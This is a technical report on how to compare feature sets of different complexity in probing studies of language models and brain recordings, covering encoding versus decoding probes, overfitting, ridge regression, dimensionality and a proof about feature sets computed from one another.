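# Comparing feature sets of different complexity in probing studies

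## Comparing feature sets by how well they predict activations

Probing is a method for finding out what a neural network represents. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called its activation at that layer. These numbers have no labels, so researchers interpret them using variables that describe the same words and can be defined without reference to the network, such as a word's class (noun, verb, adjective) or its label in a parse of the sentence (subject, object, modifier). A group of such variables is a feature set. A probe is a supervised model that relates activations to a feature set. Researchers fit it to many examples of both and use the quality of the fit as evidence about what the activations contain.

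Many probing studies cover one feature set at a time. It is harder to compare feature sets, for example to determine whether word classes or parse labels better describe what a given layer of a language model represents.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured something close to this in six language models of 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They collected English word forms that occur as both noun and verb, such as *walk*, and nouns that occur as both subject and object. They then divided the variation among the activations into shares due to the word, its class, and the particular combination of the two, with the remainder due to the surrounding text. The noun-verb and subject-object distinctions accounted for similarly small shares of the variation, 1% to 3% each, while the identity of the word accounted for 19% to 38%.

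The noun–verb comparison used 78 word forms but only two classes, and a description that sorts tokens into 78 groups has far more freedom to fit the activations than one that sorts them into two. The percentages alone therefore don't show how much of the gap between 3% and 38% comes from the models and how much from the difference in the number of groups. These models may still represent individual words much more than they represent grammar.

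### Scoring a fit

The usual score is the variance explained, or R²: the share of the variation in activations that a probe's predictions account for. Write *xᵢ* for the activation on input *i*, *x̂ᵢ* for the probe's prediction and *x̄* for the average activation. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the probe's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error from always predicting the average activation. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does only as well as that baseline scores 0. On new data, a bad probe can score below 0.

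To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, take a single unit (one of the numbers in the activation). Suppose one probe has learned to predict 2 for nouns and 6 for verbs, and another has learned to predict 3 for modifiers and 5 for everything else.

| Word | Activation | Predicted from word class | Predicted from parse label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stone* in "stone wall" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *wall* in "stone wall" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
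| *running* in "running water" | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| *run* in "they run" | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The average activation is 4, so the denominator is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The word-class probe misses by 1 each time, for a total squared error of 4 and an R² of 0.8. The parse-label probe misses by 2 each time, for a total squared error of 16 and an R² of 0.2, so word class predicts this unit much better.

For a whole layer, the sums run over all units, and units with a large variance dominate the result. Language models tend to have a few such units, so Houghton and colleagues divided each unit's activations by their standard deviation before measuring anything. This scaling can change which feature set predicts the activations best.

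The four words in the table must be held-out data, meaning words that were not used to fit the probes. A probe with many adjustable weights can match accidents of the examples it was fitted to, which makes its score on those examples too high. In *Beyond Decodability*, for instance, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) took about 180,000 tokens from BERT, an older and much-studied language model, fitted their probes on 80% of the data and scored them on the other 20%. They report 1 − R², the variance left unexplained, so lower is better in their graphs. Houghton and colleagues instead estimated each share from the agreement between two halves of the data, so that noise present in only one half cancels out.

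### Two directions

The probes in the table are encoding probes, which predict activations from features. Most probes of neural networks have been decoding probes, which predict features from activations.

Shen and colleagues ran both on wav2vec2, a speech model. Their decoding probes took the activation for a short frame of audio and predicted either the speaker or the speech sound. At the best layer for each task, the probes reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for sounds. The tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of possible answers, so the percentages are not on one scale, and we can't conclude from them that the model represents speakers more than sounds.

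To test encoding, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the activations from all their features, then refitted it leaving out one feature set at a time. Leaving out the speaker labels worsened the predictions less than leaving out the features of the speech sounds or the acoustic features such as pitch and loudness. The speaker labels therefore explained less of the activations, even though they had the higher decoding accuracy.

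A distinction can be easy to decode from activations and still account for little of their variation. Houghton and colleagues removed the average difference between nouns and verbs from every activation in their largest Pythia model, and a decoding probe could still tell the noun uses of a word from its verb uses 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet across their models, word class and its interaction with particular words together account for at most about 11% of the variation.

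In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues describe the difference between encoding and decoding with two ratios. Both have the same numerator, the mutual information between feature and response, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing it by the entropy (the total variability) of the feature gives what they call sensitivity, which decoding performance approximates. Dividing it by the entropy of the response gives specificity, which encoding performance approximates. This makes it fairly clear why encoding suits comparisons between feature sets. Changing the feature set changes the denominator of sensitivity, but the denominator of specificity stays the same because the activations are the same.

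### Restricted and unbounded probes

A researcher must also decide which functions the probe can learn. A restricted probe is limited to a stated class, most often linear functions, which predict each unit's activation as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. An unbounded probe can learn any function and has enough data to do so. No one can fit such a probe, but large neural networks used as probes come close enough for its properties to matter.

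The standard example of the problem with unbounded probes comes from vision. A sufficiently powerful decoder could tell pictures of faces from pictures of houses using only the activity of the retina, since the rest of the visual system gets this information from the retina. But nobody would say that the retina represents faces, because the decoder would be doing the processing that several later stages of the brain normally do.

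Encoding probes have a similar problem. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher testing whether an early or a late layer of an image-recognition network better predicts activity in a part of the visual cortex. If the probe is flexible enough, it can compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, and the difference the researcher wanted to measure disappears. For this reason, studies that compare feature sets have often used linear probes.

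### From better fit to closer representation

These examples involve brains because neuroscientists used the method first. They were fitting models between stimuli and brain recordings in the early 2000s, well over a decade before researchers applied the idea to artificial networks, and some of the best evidence on comparing feature sets still comes from brain data. Most of it uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A voxel is roughly the counterpart of a unit in a network. However, the same picture evokes a slightly different brain response each time, so even a perfect model of the brain could not reach an R² of 1 on single recordings. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same activation every time for the same input, so in principle some set of features can explain all of it.

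Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) argued in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* for comparing feature sets with encoding models. A photograph can be described by its local edges and textures or by its scene category. A decoder for categories is scored in percent correct and a decoder for edges by a measure such as correlation, and there is no good way to tell which score is higher. Encoding models avoid this problem because both feature sets are used to predict the same voxels and are scored on how well they predict them. When the group made this comparison, edges and textures predicted the early visual areas well and scene categories predicted later ones, which agrees with what was already known about the visual system.

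They conclude only that a region "preferentially" represents the features that predict its activity better. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a recent tutorial, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) instead call the feature set that predicts a voxel best the best hypothesis about what that voxel represents. They add that many voxels represent several feature sets together, so the best-predicting set may not capture everything a voxel represents.

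Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the argument to machine learning. They sort probing studies by research goal, and they recommend an encoding probe when the goal is to decide which of several feature sets corresponds best to a system's internal representations. Crediting Naselaris and colleagues, they argue that if two feature sets are equally decodable but one explains more of the variance in the system, that one is probably closer to the "true" underlying representation. In their example, a probe predicts activations better from phonetic features than from syntactic ones, and they conclude that the system is closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one.

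This goes a step further than Naselaris and colleagues, who ranked two sets of features by saying that a region prefers one to the other. Calling a set closer to the "true" representation suggests that such a representation exists, but the 2021 paper offers no measure of closeness apart from the fit itself. The quotation marks around "true" may be there for this reason. The paper also says only that the set is "probably" closer, and much of the inference depends on when that word is justified.

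In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) compared two styles of parse tree in BERT and an earlier model, ELMo, across 13 languages. Universal Dependencies treats *table* as the head of the phrase "on the table", while its surface-syntactic variant treats *on* as the head. Both models showed a preference for Universal Dependencies. Ivanova and colleagues cite the study as an example of using probes to choose between theories of syntax, although its probe decoded trees from activations rather than predicting activations from trees. The strength of the preference was also correlated with differences in tree shape, so it is possible that one style's trees are simply easier for a probe to recover.

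### Two warnings

After recommending this comparison, Ivanova and colleagues ask researchers to check that the feature sets are commensurable, meaning that neither has an advantage from its complexity alone. If one set is much more complex than the other, it will probably fit better. Their extreme example compares a feature set that contains every letter of every word in a sentence with one that contains only syntactic labels. "The cat slept" and "A dog barked" have the same labels (determiner, noun, verb), so a probe that has only the labels must make the same prediction for both. The letters distinguish any two different sentences, so they will almost certainly fit better. That would be little evidence that the network's representation is closer to spelling than to syntax, because the letters are just the input written out again.

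The same thing happens less obviously in ordinary studies. Shen and colleagues found that lexical features explained more of BERT's activations than syntactic features did. Their lexical set gives each word a vector of 100 numbers, while their syntactic set has word classes, parse labels and a few counts such as the word's depth in the parse tree. They say that a set's measured contribution depends on its size and richness, and that readers should treat rankings across sets with caution.

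The other warning is that comparing two feature sets with an unbounded probe provides "no insight whatsoever" if there is a deterministic mapping from one to the other, meaning a fixed rule that computes the second exactly from the first. The probe can apply the rule itself, much as in the example of the early and late layers. This warning applies to letters and syntactic labels whenever a parsing program computes the labels from the text, as in the study by Shen and colleagues. It does not apply to Houghton and colleagues' words and classes, because every word in their sample occurs in both classes, so knowing that the word is *walk* does not settle whether it is a noun. The warning about complexity still applies in full to their comparison.

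Ivanova and colleagues state both warnings in a few sentences, without proving them or giving a procedure for making two feature sets comparable. Whether their phrase "no insight whatsoever" is accurate depends on whether the rule also works in reverse. The next sections test both warnings, starting with complexity.

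## Why a richer feature set fits better

The warning about complexity from Ivanova and colleagues covers two effects, and held-out data remove only the first. A feature set can be richer because it has more dimensions, which give the probe more weights to match chance patterns in the fitting data. It can also be richer because it distinguishes more inputs, and so carries more information about anything the network computes from them. The two usually go together, but not always. Numbering the sentences of a corpus 1, 2, 3 and so on produces a one-dimensional feature set that identifies every sentence, whereas 500 random numbers drawn afresh for every token carry no information despite their 500 dimensions.

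### Fitting noise

Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to one unit on *n* tokens, using *p* features that have nothing to do with that unit. Least squares, the standard method, picks the weights that give the smallest total squared error on those tokens. The expected score on the same tokens is

$$E[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

A unit's activations on *n* tokens, with their average subtracted, form a vector whose *n* entries sum to zero, so the vector lies in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. Each feature, treated the same way, is another vector in that space. The probe can produce any weighted sum of the *p* feature vectors, and these sums fill a flat subspace of *p* dimensions. Least squares picks the point in the subspace closest to the activation vector, and R² is the share of that vector's squared length that lies inside the subspace. If the activations are unrelated to the features, no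 direction is special, so the squared length spreads evenly on average over all *n* − 1 dimensions, and the average R² is *p*/(*n* − 1).

With 1,000 tokens, 10 irrelevant features give an R² of about 0.01, and 500 give about 0.50. With 999, the probe fits any set of activations exactly.

Labels count as features too. A probe needs 77 features to sort tokens into 78 groups, because the last group serves as the baseline. With labels assigned at random to 1,000 tokens, 78 word labels would reach an R² of about 0.08 and two word classes about 0.001. Houghton and colleagues compared two halves of their data, which cancels this chance fit, so it doesn't explain the gap they found between words and word classes. Their comparison doesn't remove the difference in information between 78 groups and two.

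On held-out data, the irrelevant features make predictions worse, because their weights match chance patterns that the new tokens don't share. If the 500 irrelevant features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their expected held-out R² is about −1, which means twice the squared error of always predicting the average. Ten irrelevant features lower R² by only about 0.01. These figures assume that the training and held-out data are separate. If neighbouring tokens from one passage fall on both sides of the split, they share some chance patterns, and part of the training gain carries over to the held-out data.

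### Adding information

The best achievable R² is the score of the best probe when data are unlimited, so that noise has no effect. Adding a feature set B to a set A can never lower this score, because any probe on A is also a probe on A and B together that ignores B (in the linear case, by giving every feature in B a weight of zero).

For an unbounded probe it is easy to see how much the extra features add. The best prediction from A is the average activation of all inputs that have the same value of A. Write this average as *m*(A), and the average over inputs that share both A and B as *m*(A, B). Then

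$$E\lVert x - m(A,B)\rVert^2 = E\lVert x - m(A)\rVert^2 - E\lVert m(A,B) - m(A)\rVert^2$$

The last term is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if splitting A's groups further by B leaves their averages unchanged, which almost never happens with real activations. Testing on held-out data doesn't remove this gain, because the finer groups really do predict better.

In the extreme case, the features identify every input. Each group of inputs with the same feature values then has only one activation, because the network's weights are fixed, and the group's average is that activation. The best achievable R² is therefore 1 at every layer, even for an untrained network with random weights or an arbitrary list of numbers assigned to the inputs. Since this score would be the same for every possible network, it can't be evidence about the one being studied. A feature set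 that *nearly* identifies each input comes close to the same result, because it leaves unexplained only the variance within its small groups.

The four words in the previous section's table are a small example of this, if we treat them as the whole population. Their activations were 1, 3, 5 and 7. Word class alone reached an R² of 0.8, and parse label alone reached 0.2. Together, the two labels separate all four words (noun as modifier, noun otherwise, verb form as modifier, verb form otherwise), so an unbounded probe reaches 1. It would also reach 1 with any other four activations.

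### What a linear probe can do with letters

If a network receives only a sentence, the sentence's letters and a token's position determine the activation for that token. An unbounded probe on letters therefore reaches an R² of 1 at every layer, but one on syntactic labels can't, because many different sentences share the same labels.

A linear probe may not fit better with a richer feature set. If the four activations in the table were 1, 7, 7 and 1, the two nouns would average 4, and so would the two verb forms, the modifiers and the non-modifiers. Word class alone would then score 0, as would parse label alone. A linear probe with both features would also score 0, because it can only add a fixed amount for the class to a fixed amount for the label. The two features together still determine the activation, so an unbounded probe, which can look up each combination, would score 1.

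Raw letters are hard for a linear probe to use. One encoding of a sentence of up to 60 characters has a column for each letter (or space) in each place, which makes 27 × 60 = 1,620 columns. The probe then gives "c in fifth place" the same contribution in "The cat", "The cot" and "The car". What it learns from "The cat slept" is also of little use for "A cat slept", where "cat" starts two places earlier. With that many columns and so little to gain from each, raw letters could easily lose to a few dozen syntactic labels. Ivanova and colleagues claim that letters would almost certainly fit better, but they don't specify a probe for their example. The claim is safe for a flexible probe with plenty of data but doubtful for a linear one.

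*When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel with movies instead of text. The study predicted viewers' fMRI responses either from raw pixels or from features that a pretrained video network computes from the movie. In principle the pixels contain everything the network can extract from them. Yet on one dataset the network's features scored 35% higher than the pixels with a linear predictor, and 13% higher with a more flexible nonlinear one. This is roughly what one would expect if the advantage comes from information that a linear fit can't reach in the pixels. The test isn't clean, though, because the inputs also differed in preprocessing and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, in dimension.

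### The ranking can change with the amount of data

A larger feature set has a higher best achievable score, but it also loses more to noise when data is limited. For Gaussian data, one can calculate this tradeoff exactly.

Let the features and the activation be jointly Gaussian with means of zero, and let R² stand for the best achievable value. The ideal probe leaves a share 1 − R² of the variance unexplained. A probe fitted by least squares on *n* tokens has weights that are slightly off, and the errors in the weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where σ² is the unexplained variance and X is the *n*-by-*p* table of features. For Gaussian features with covariance Σ, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(*n* − *p* − 1). To get the extra error on a new token we multiply by the covariance of that token's features, which is Σ again, and sum over the features. The Σ cancels, and the extra error is σ²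 times *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1). As a share of the activation's variance, the expected held-out error is therefore

$$(1-R^2)\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right) = (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

This holds for *n* greater than *p* + 1, and the result hardly changes if the probe also estimates a constant. Setting R² to 0 and *p* to 500 gives the held-out score of about −1 mentioned above.

Compare a set of 10 features whose best achievable R² is 0.30 with a set of 300 features whose best achievable R² is 0.40. Their expected errors are equal when

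$$\frac{0.70}{n-11} = \frac{0.60}{n-301}$$

which gives *n* = 2,041. With fewer tokens the small set wins, and with more tokens the large one does. The table has the expected held-out R² at several sample sizes. Its last column is for ridge regression, which the next part explains.

| Tokens used for fitting | 10 features, least squares | 300 features, least squares | 300 features, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
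| 500 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2,041 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With probes scored properly on held-out data, a researcher with 1,000 tokens would report that the small set explains twice as much as the large one, and a researcher with 20,000 tokens would report the opposite. Scoring the probes on the same 1,000 tokens used to fit them would make the large set seem far ahead, at about 0.58 compared with 0.31 for the small set.

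The crossover also depends on how much better the large set can get than the small one. If the large set's best achievable R² were 0.32 instead of 0.40, it would need about 10,160 tokens to catch up. So when two sets have nearly the same information, the amount of data can easily decide which one scores higher. Scoring both at several sample sizes helps show whether the curves have levelled off.

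Studies of language models often have so many tokens that the loss to noise hardly matters. Shen and colleagues fitted their probes to BERT on about 144,000 tokens, and their lexical vectors have 100 numbers each. By the formula, the loss to noise raises the unexplained variance by less than 0.1%. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller, but even if it were a hundred times smaller, the increase would only be about 7%. Almost all of any advantage the lexical set got from its size in that study therefore came from information, and more held-out data wouldn't remove it.

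### What ridge regularisation changes

Few researchers use plain least squares with large feature sets. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This pulls the weights towards zero, so they fit noise in the fitting data less closely, and the probe still works when there are more features than tokens. Researchers normally choose the strength of the penalty by trying several values on held-out data.

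The last column of the table assumes the best possible ridge penalty and 300 uncorrelated features of equal variance that share the predictive information evenly (the values are large-sample approximations). At 500 tokens, ridge raises a very poor score to a modest one, and the large set overtakes the small one at about 1,500 tokens instead of about 2,040. At 20,000 tokens, ridge makes almost no difference. Ridge generally makes large sets look better because it reduces what they lose to noise without reducing their information advantage. Unlike description-length methods, it does not penalize the number of features.

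Ridge regression also makes the scale of the features matter. Under least squares, multiplying a feature by ten doesn't change the probe's predictions, because the weight becomes ten times smaller. Ridge penalizes the smaller weight less, so the probe relies more on that feature. For the same reason, a ridge probe first learns the combinations of features that vary a lot, and needs more data to learn the others.

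Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, put this into a formula and tested it on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Their set-up reverses the roles in this report. The brain is the system under study, and the activations of an image-recognition network are the feature set. They split the features into uncorrelated directions, each with a variance λᵢ. The share of the brain response that lies along direction *i* is *Wᵢ*, and the expected held-out error after fitting on *n* images is

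$$E(n) = \sum_i W_i E_i(n), \qquad E_i(n) = \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{(n\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

κ and γ depend on the penalty, on *n* and on all the variances. The probe predicts a direction well once *n*λᵢ is large compared with κ. With few images, only the high-variance directions contribute, and the low-variance ones start to contribute as *n* grows. Canatar and colleagues therefore warn that the ranking of models may depend on how a study splits its data. Across 516 layers of 32 networks, the formula's predictions matched the measured errors for the higher visual areas with an R² of 0.97.

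So the number of features is not quite the right measure of size. If a set has 1,000 features but nearly all its variance lies along 20 directions, then with little data it behaves much like a set of 20. Researchers often summarise this with the effective dimensionality, defined as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three directions with equal variance have an effective dimensionality of 3. If the variances are 98, 1 and 1, it is about 1.04.

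### Evidence from brain recordings

Most of the evidence on whether scores rise with dimensionality in practice comes from studies that predict brain activity, where data are scarcer and noisier than in a language model. The results don't transfer directly to probes of networks, but both kinds of study use the same regressions.

The clearest case of one feature set changing size within a study is *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used fMRI scans of 66 people aged 5 to 22 who had watched two cartoon clips. A multimodal language model described every 0.8 seconds of film, and another model turned each description into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers reduced these vectors to the 64 directions with the most variance. They then fitted a joint ridge model that combined these 64 features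 with 128 visual features from an early layer of an image-recognition network and six social ratings, such as how many people were on screen. The visual features predicted activity across nearly the whole cortex, while the descriptions did so mainly in visual and attention regions.

With 128 directions of the descriptions instead of 64, the descriptions predicted activity in most of the cortex. Their average R² rose substantially, and in places they did better than the visual features, particularly in a network of frontal and parietal regions involved in control. The film, the descriptions and the brains were the same in both analyses. So the contrast in the paper's abstract, between widespread prediction from visual features and selective prediction from descriptions, depends on the choice of 64 directions.

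All these scores come from held-out stretches of film, so the extra directions can't have raised them by fitting noise. The extra directions carry more of the information in the original 768 numbers. Each fit used about 770 time points. Every feature enters at three time delays, so the main model had 594 columns and the larger one had 786. Because the larger model had more columns than time points, least squares would have had no unique solution. Ridge regression made the comparison possible. Huang and colleagues caution that the descriptions and the visual features overlap, so some of the increase may be credit that moved from one set to the other within the joint model.

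Their visual features went through a similar change. At first they averaged each of the image network's 64 channels over the whole picture, but the resulting 64 numbers per frame explained little even in visual regions. Keeping the full map of 46,656 numbers and reducing it to 128 directions worked much better. This doubled the dimensions, but it also restored information that averaging had discarded about where each edge was in the picture, which early visual areas are sensitive to.

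An older result is only weak evidence against this. In an appendix to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) tested whether the number of features in a network's best layer correlated with its score on recordings from two areas of monkey visual cortex. In V4, a middle stage, there was a moderate correlation (0.46) among layers with more than 1,000 features. In IT, a later stage that supports object recognition, there was no correlation at any size. But they had already reduced the features to 1,000 directions, and their regression then reduced those to 25 combinations, so a layer with 100,000 features entered the fit at the same size as one with 1,000. The result mostly shows that the original number of features matters little once all layers are reduced to the same number.

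*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) examined effective dimensionality instead, across 568 layers of image-recognition networks. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted held-out responses better in monkey IT and in a comparable region of the human brain. The relation was weaker in other visual areas and absent in monkey V1, the first stage of visual cortex. It held for the same layer across differently trained networks, where the number of units and the depth were constant. It also held with a method that fits no weights, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation.

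They suggest this could happen because a feature set with one effective dimension can explain the brain only if that dimension is the right one, while a set with very many can be wrong in most of them and still contain the ones the brain uses. In their simulations, dimensionality drove the scores when the sets differed a lot in dimensionality and all had at least some overlap with the brain. They conclude that high-dimensional networks should generally predict better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional, so a better fit does not necessarily mean a closer representation.

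The finding doesn't hold everywhere. Canatar and colleagues found that effective dimensionality did not track prediction error well in their data. This is because the error in their formula depends on *Wᵢ* as well as on the variances, so having many directions doesn't help if the brain response doesn't lie along them. They combined the variances of a trained network with the *Wᵢ* of an untrained one, and the reverse, and found that most of the trained network's advantage in predicting IT came from the *Wᵢ*. An earlier preprint that compared very different trained networks had also found no correlation. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that effective dimensionality means different things in different architectures, so only networks of similar design are comparable. That is a fair point, but it also limits their own result to such networks, and word classes differ from lexical vectors far more than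 two image networks differ from each other.

Since then the debate has been over what the correlation means where it does appear. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, argue that studies of this kind have mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression, and that the best-predicting networks need not be the most brain-like. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, interpret the correlation more favourably. They measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer of six language models, which is the number of axes, curved ones included, along which the activations vary (a spiral drawn in three dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1). The layers with the highest intrinsic dimension were generally the best at predicting fMRI responses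 to podcasts, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the language models. They take this as a sign that these layers represent abstract meaning, and don't think that high dimensionality itself causes the good prediction. As support, they found that fine-tuning models to better predict brain responses raised both the intrinsic dimension and the semantic content of the models' representations.

The same results would also appear if a layer scored well just because it contains a lot of information about the text, some of which the brain also happens to carry. A single layer of a language model has thousands of features, and *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that any combination of them may be responsible for the prediction. The layers with the highest dimensionality also don't always predict best. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations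 Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), where embeddings of image captions predicted responses to the images, the best layers came just after the last high-dimensional phase.

Two further studies are relevant to whether a better score identifies the right feature set. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, predicted fMRI responses to photographs from pretrained networks and from networks with random weights. In some cases the two scored about the same but recovered different parts of the brain response. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) ran a direct test on models of human behaviour by simulating data from a known model, fitting all the candidates to it, and checking whether the true model fit best. With a flexible linear fit for each candidate, the true model fit best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of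 simulated trials. More data helped only up to a point, and the effective dimensionality of the fitted features was one of the factors associated with the wrong choices.

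## When one feature set can be computed from the other

Researchers often compare feature sets where one can be computed from the other by a fixed rule. For example, a pronunciation dictionary turns spellings into sounds, and fine-grained word classes (singular noun, plural noun) can be merged into a coarser one (noun). Ivanova and colleagues warned that comparing such a pair with an unbounded probe provides "no insight whatsoever". For encoding probes, a short proof shows that this claim is correct if the rule can be reversed, but too strong if it can't.

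### The coarser set can never win

Let X be the activation, Y any feature set, and *m*(Y), as in the previous section, the average activation of inputs that share a value of Y (the conditional mean, E[X|Y]). For any function *f* that a probe on Y might learn,

$$E\lVert X - f(Y)\rVert^2 = E\lVert X - m(Y)\rVert^2 + E\lVert m(Y) - f(Y)\rVert^2$$

The probe's error X − *f*(Y) is the sum of X − *m*(Y) and *m*(Y) − *f*(Y), where *m*(Y) is the mean of X given Y. When we square this sum and average over inputs, the cross term vanishes, because among inputs that share a value of Y, *m*(Y) − *f*(Y) is constant and X − *m*(Y) averages to zero. The probe affects only the average of (*m*(Y) − *f*(Y))², which is zero when *f* = *m*. The best unbounded probe therefore predicts the conditional mean.

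Now let B = *g*(A), so that a rule *g* computes feature set B from feature set A. A probe on A can apply the rule itself and then predict *m*(B), which makes *m*(B) one of the functions *f* available to it. Putting A in place of Y and *m*(B) in place of *f* gives

$$E\lVert X - m(B)\rVert^2 = E\lVert X - m(A)\rVert^2 + E\lVert m(A) - m(B)\rVert^2$$

and dividing by the variance of X turns the errors into scores:

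$$R^2(A) - R^2(B) = \frac{E\lVert m(A) - m(B)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The right-hand side can't be negative, so B never beats A. It is zero when *g* merges only groups of inputs that have the same average activation. If *g* is invertible, it merges no groups, so the gap is zero in every network.

Statisticians use the same quantity to measure how much a variable matters for a prediction. *Floodgate* (2020) defines it without dividing by the variance, and notes that replacing a variable with any one-to-one function of itself leaves the quantity unchanged.

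Suppose one unit of a network has the activations below for four words, and someone has also given each word an arbitrary number.

| Word | Arbitrary number | Class | Activation | Predicted from the word or its number | Predicted from the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 407 | noun | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *dog* | 12 | noun | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *run* | 95 | verb | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| *eat* | 3 | verb | 10 | 10 | 8 |

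The average activation is 5, and the total squared deviation from it is 16 + 4 + 1 + 25 = 46. Word identity predicts every activation exactly, so it explains 100% of the variance. Word class is off by 1, 1, 2 and 2, for a squared error of 10, so it explains 36/46, or 78%. The formula gives the same 22-point gap, because the two columns of predictions differ by 1, 1, 2 and 2.

The arbitrary numbers also explain 100%. They contain no information about English, but an unbounded probe can use each one as an index to look up the matching activation. (A linear probe can't do this, so the numbers would score far below the words.) Spelling and dictionary definitions would also reach 100%, provided no two words share a definition. A researcher testing whether this unit follows the form of words or their meaning would get a perfect score for both, as they would for any other unit.

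### How much of the warning holds

For invertible rules, "no insight whatsoever" is literally true, since the researcher could have predicted a tie without running the network. With a one-way rule, the researcher still knows which set will win or tie, but not by how much. Three imaginary units illustrate what determines the size of the gap.

| Activations for *cat*, *dog*, *run*, *eat* | Word identity | Word class | Gap |
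|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6, 10 | 100% | 78% | 22 points |
| 2, 2, 8, 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1, 9, 2, 8 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The unit with activations 2, 2, 8, 8 responds only to word class, while the unit with 1, 9, 2, 8 varies only within the classes. The gap distinguishes them because it measures how much activations vary among inputs that the coarser set treats as the same. This is information about the network, so the warning is too strong for one-way rules.

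The table also shows a problem with assuming that the feature set with the better fit is closer to what the unit represents. "Noun or verb" perfectly describes the unit with activations 2, 2, 8, 8, yet it only ties with word identity, and it couldn't fit better than word identity on any unit. A researcher who chooses the coarser description after a tie is relying on a preference for simplicity, not on the scores.

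Word identity scores 100% in every row because the word is the whole input in this example. Whenever the richer set identifies every input, the gap is 1 − R²(B), and of the two scores, only the coarser set's depends on the network. A study that compared letters with syntactic labels using an unbounded probe could therefore leave out the letters and report only how much the labels explain.

When the richer set doesn't fix the input, both scores depend on the network. Houghton and colleagues' data include such a comparison, between a word with its class (*walk* as a verb) and the word alone. The share they found for class and its interaction with particular words, at most about 11%, is roughly the gap between the scores of those two descriptions. The gap is a meaningful result about six language models, although its sign was predictable.

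The proof does not cover pairs in which neither feature set can be computed from the other. In the four-word example, "begins with a vowel" is true only of *eat* and explains 72% of the variance in the activations 1, 3, 6 and 10, slightly less than word class. If *cat* and *eat* swapped activations, "begins with a vowel" would explain 46% and word class only 20%. The ranking therefore depends on the network, so an unbounded probe can help in choosing between the two sets.

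The theorem assumes unlimited data. Suppose a researcher fits both probes on the four words and tests them on a fifth, *sleep*. The word-class probe predicts 8, the average for verbs. The word-identity probe has no entry for *sleep* and can do no better than predict the overall average of 5. If *sleep* has an activation near 8, the coarser set predicts it better. The theorem rules this out only for a probe that was fitted on every word. Real probes are always somewhere between these two situations.

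### Predicting binary digits from decimal ones

An invertible rule can connect two descriptions that are organised quite differently. Cognitive scientists made this point about brain recordings with a simulation in which the "brain" stored numbers in binary. They used the numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli, their five decimal digits as features, and their 17 binary digits as the responses of 17 voxels. They fitted a linear regression to predict each binary digit from the decimal digits on 90% of the numbers, and used it to predict the binary patterns of the rest. For each held-out number, they ranked all the held-out patterns by their distance from the prediction. On average, the correct pattern ranked above about 70% of the patterns, compared with 50% by chance.

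The simulated brain contained no decimal digits, yet the encoding model met the usual standard for success by predicting responses to numbers it was not trained on. The regression worked because the two notations describe the same quantities and are therefore systematically related. Similarly, if ratings of words for colour, sound and motion predict the activity of some brain region, the region might use those sensory features or something else that correlates with them.

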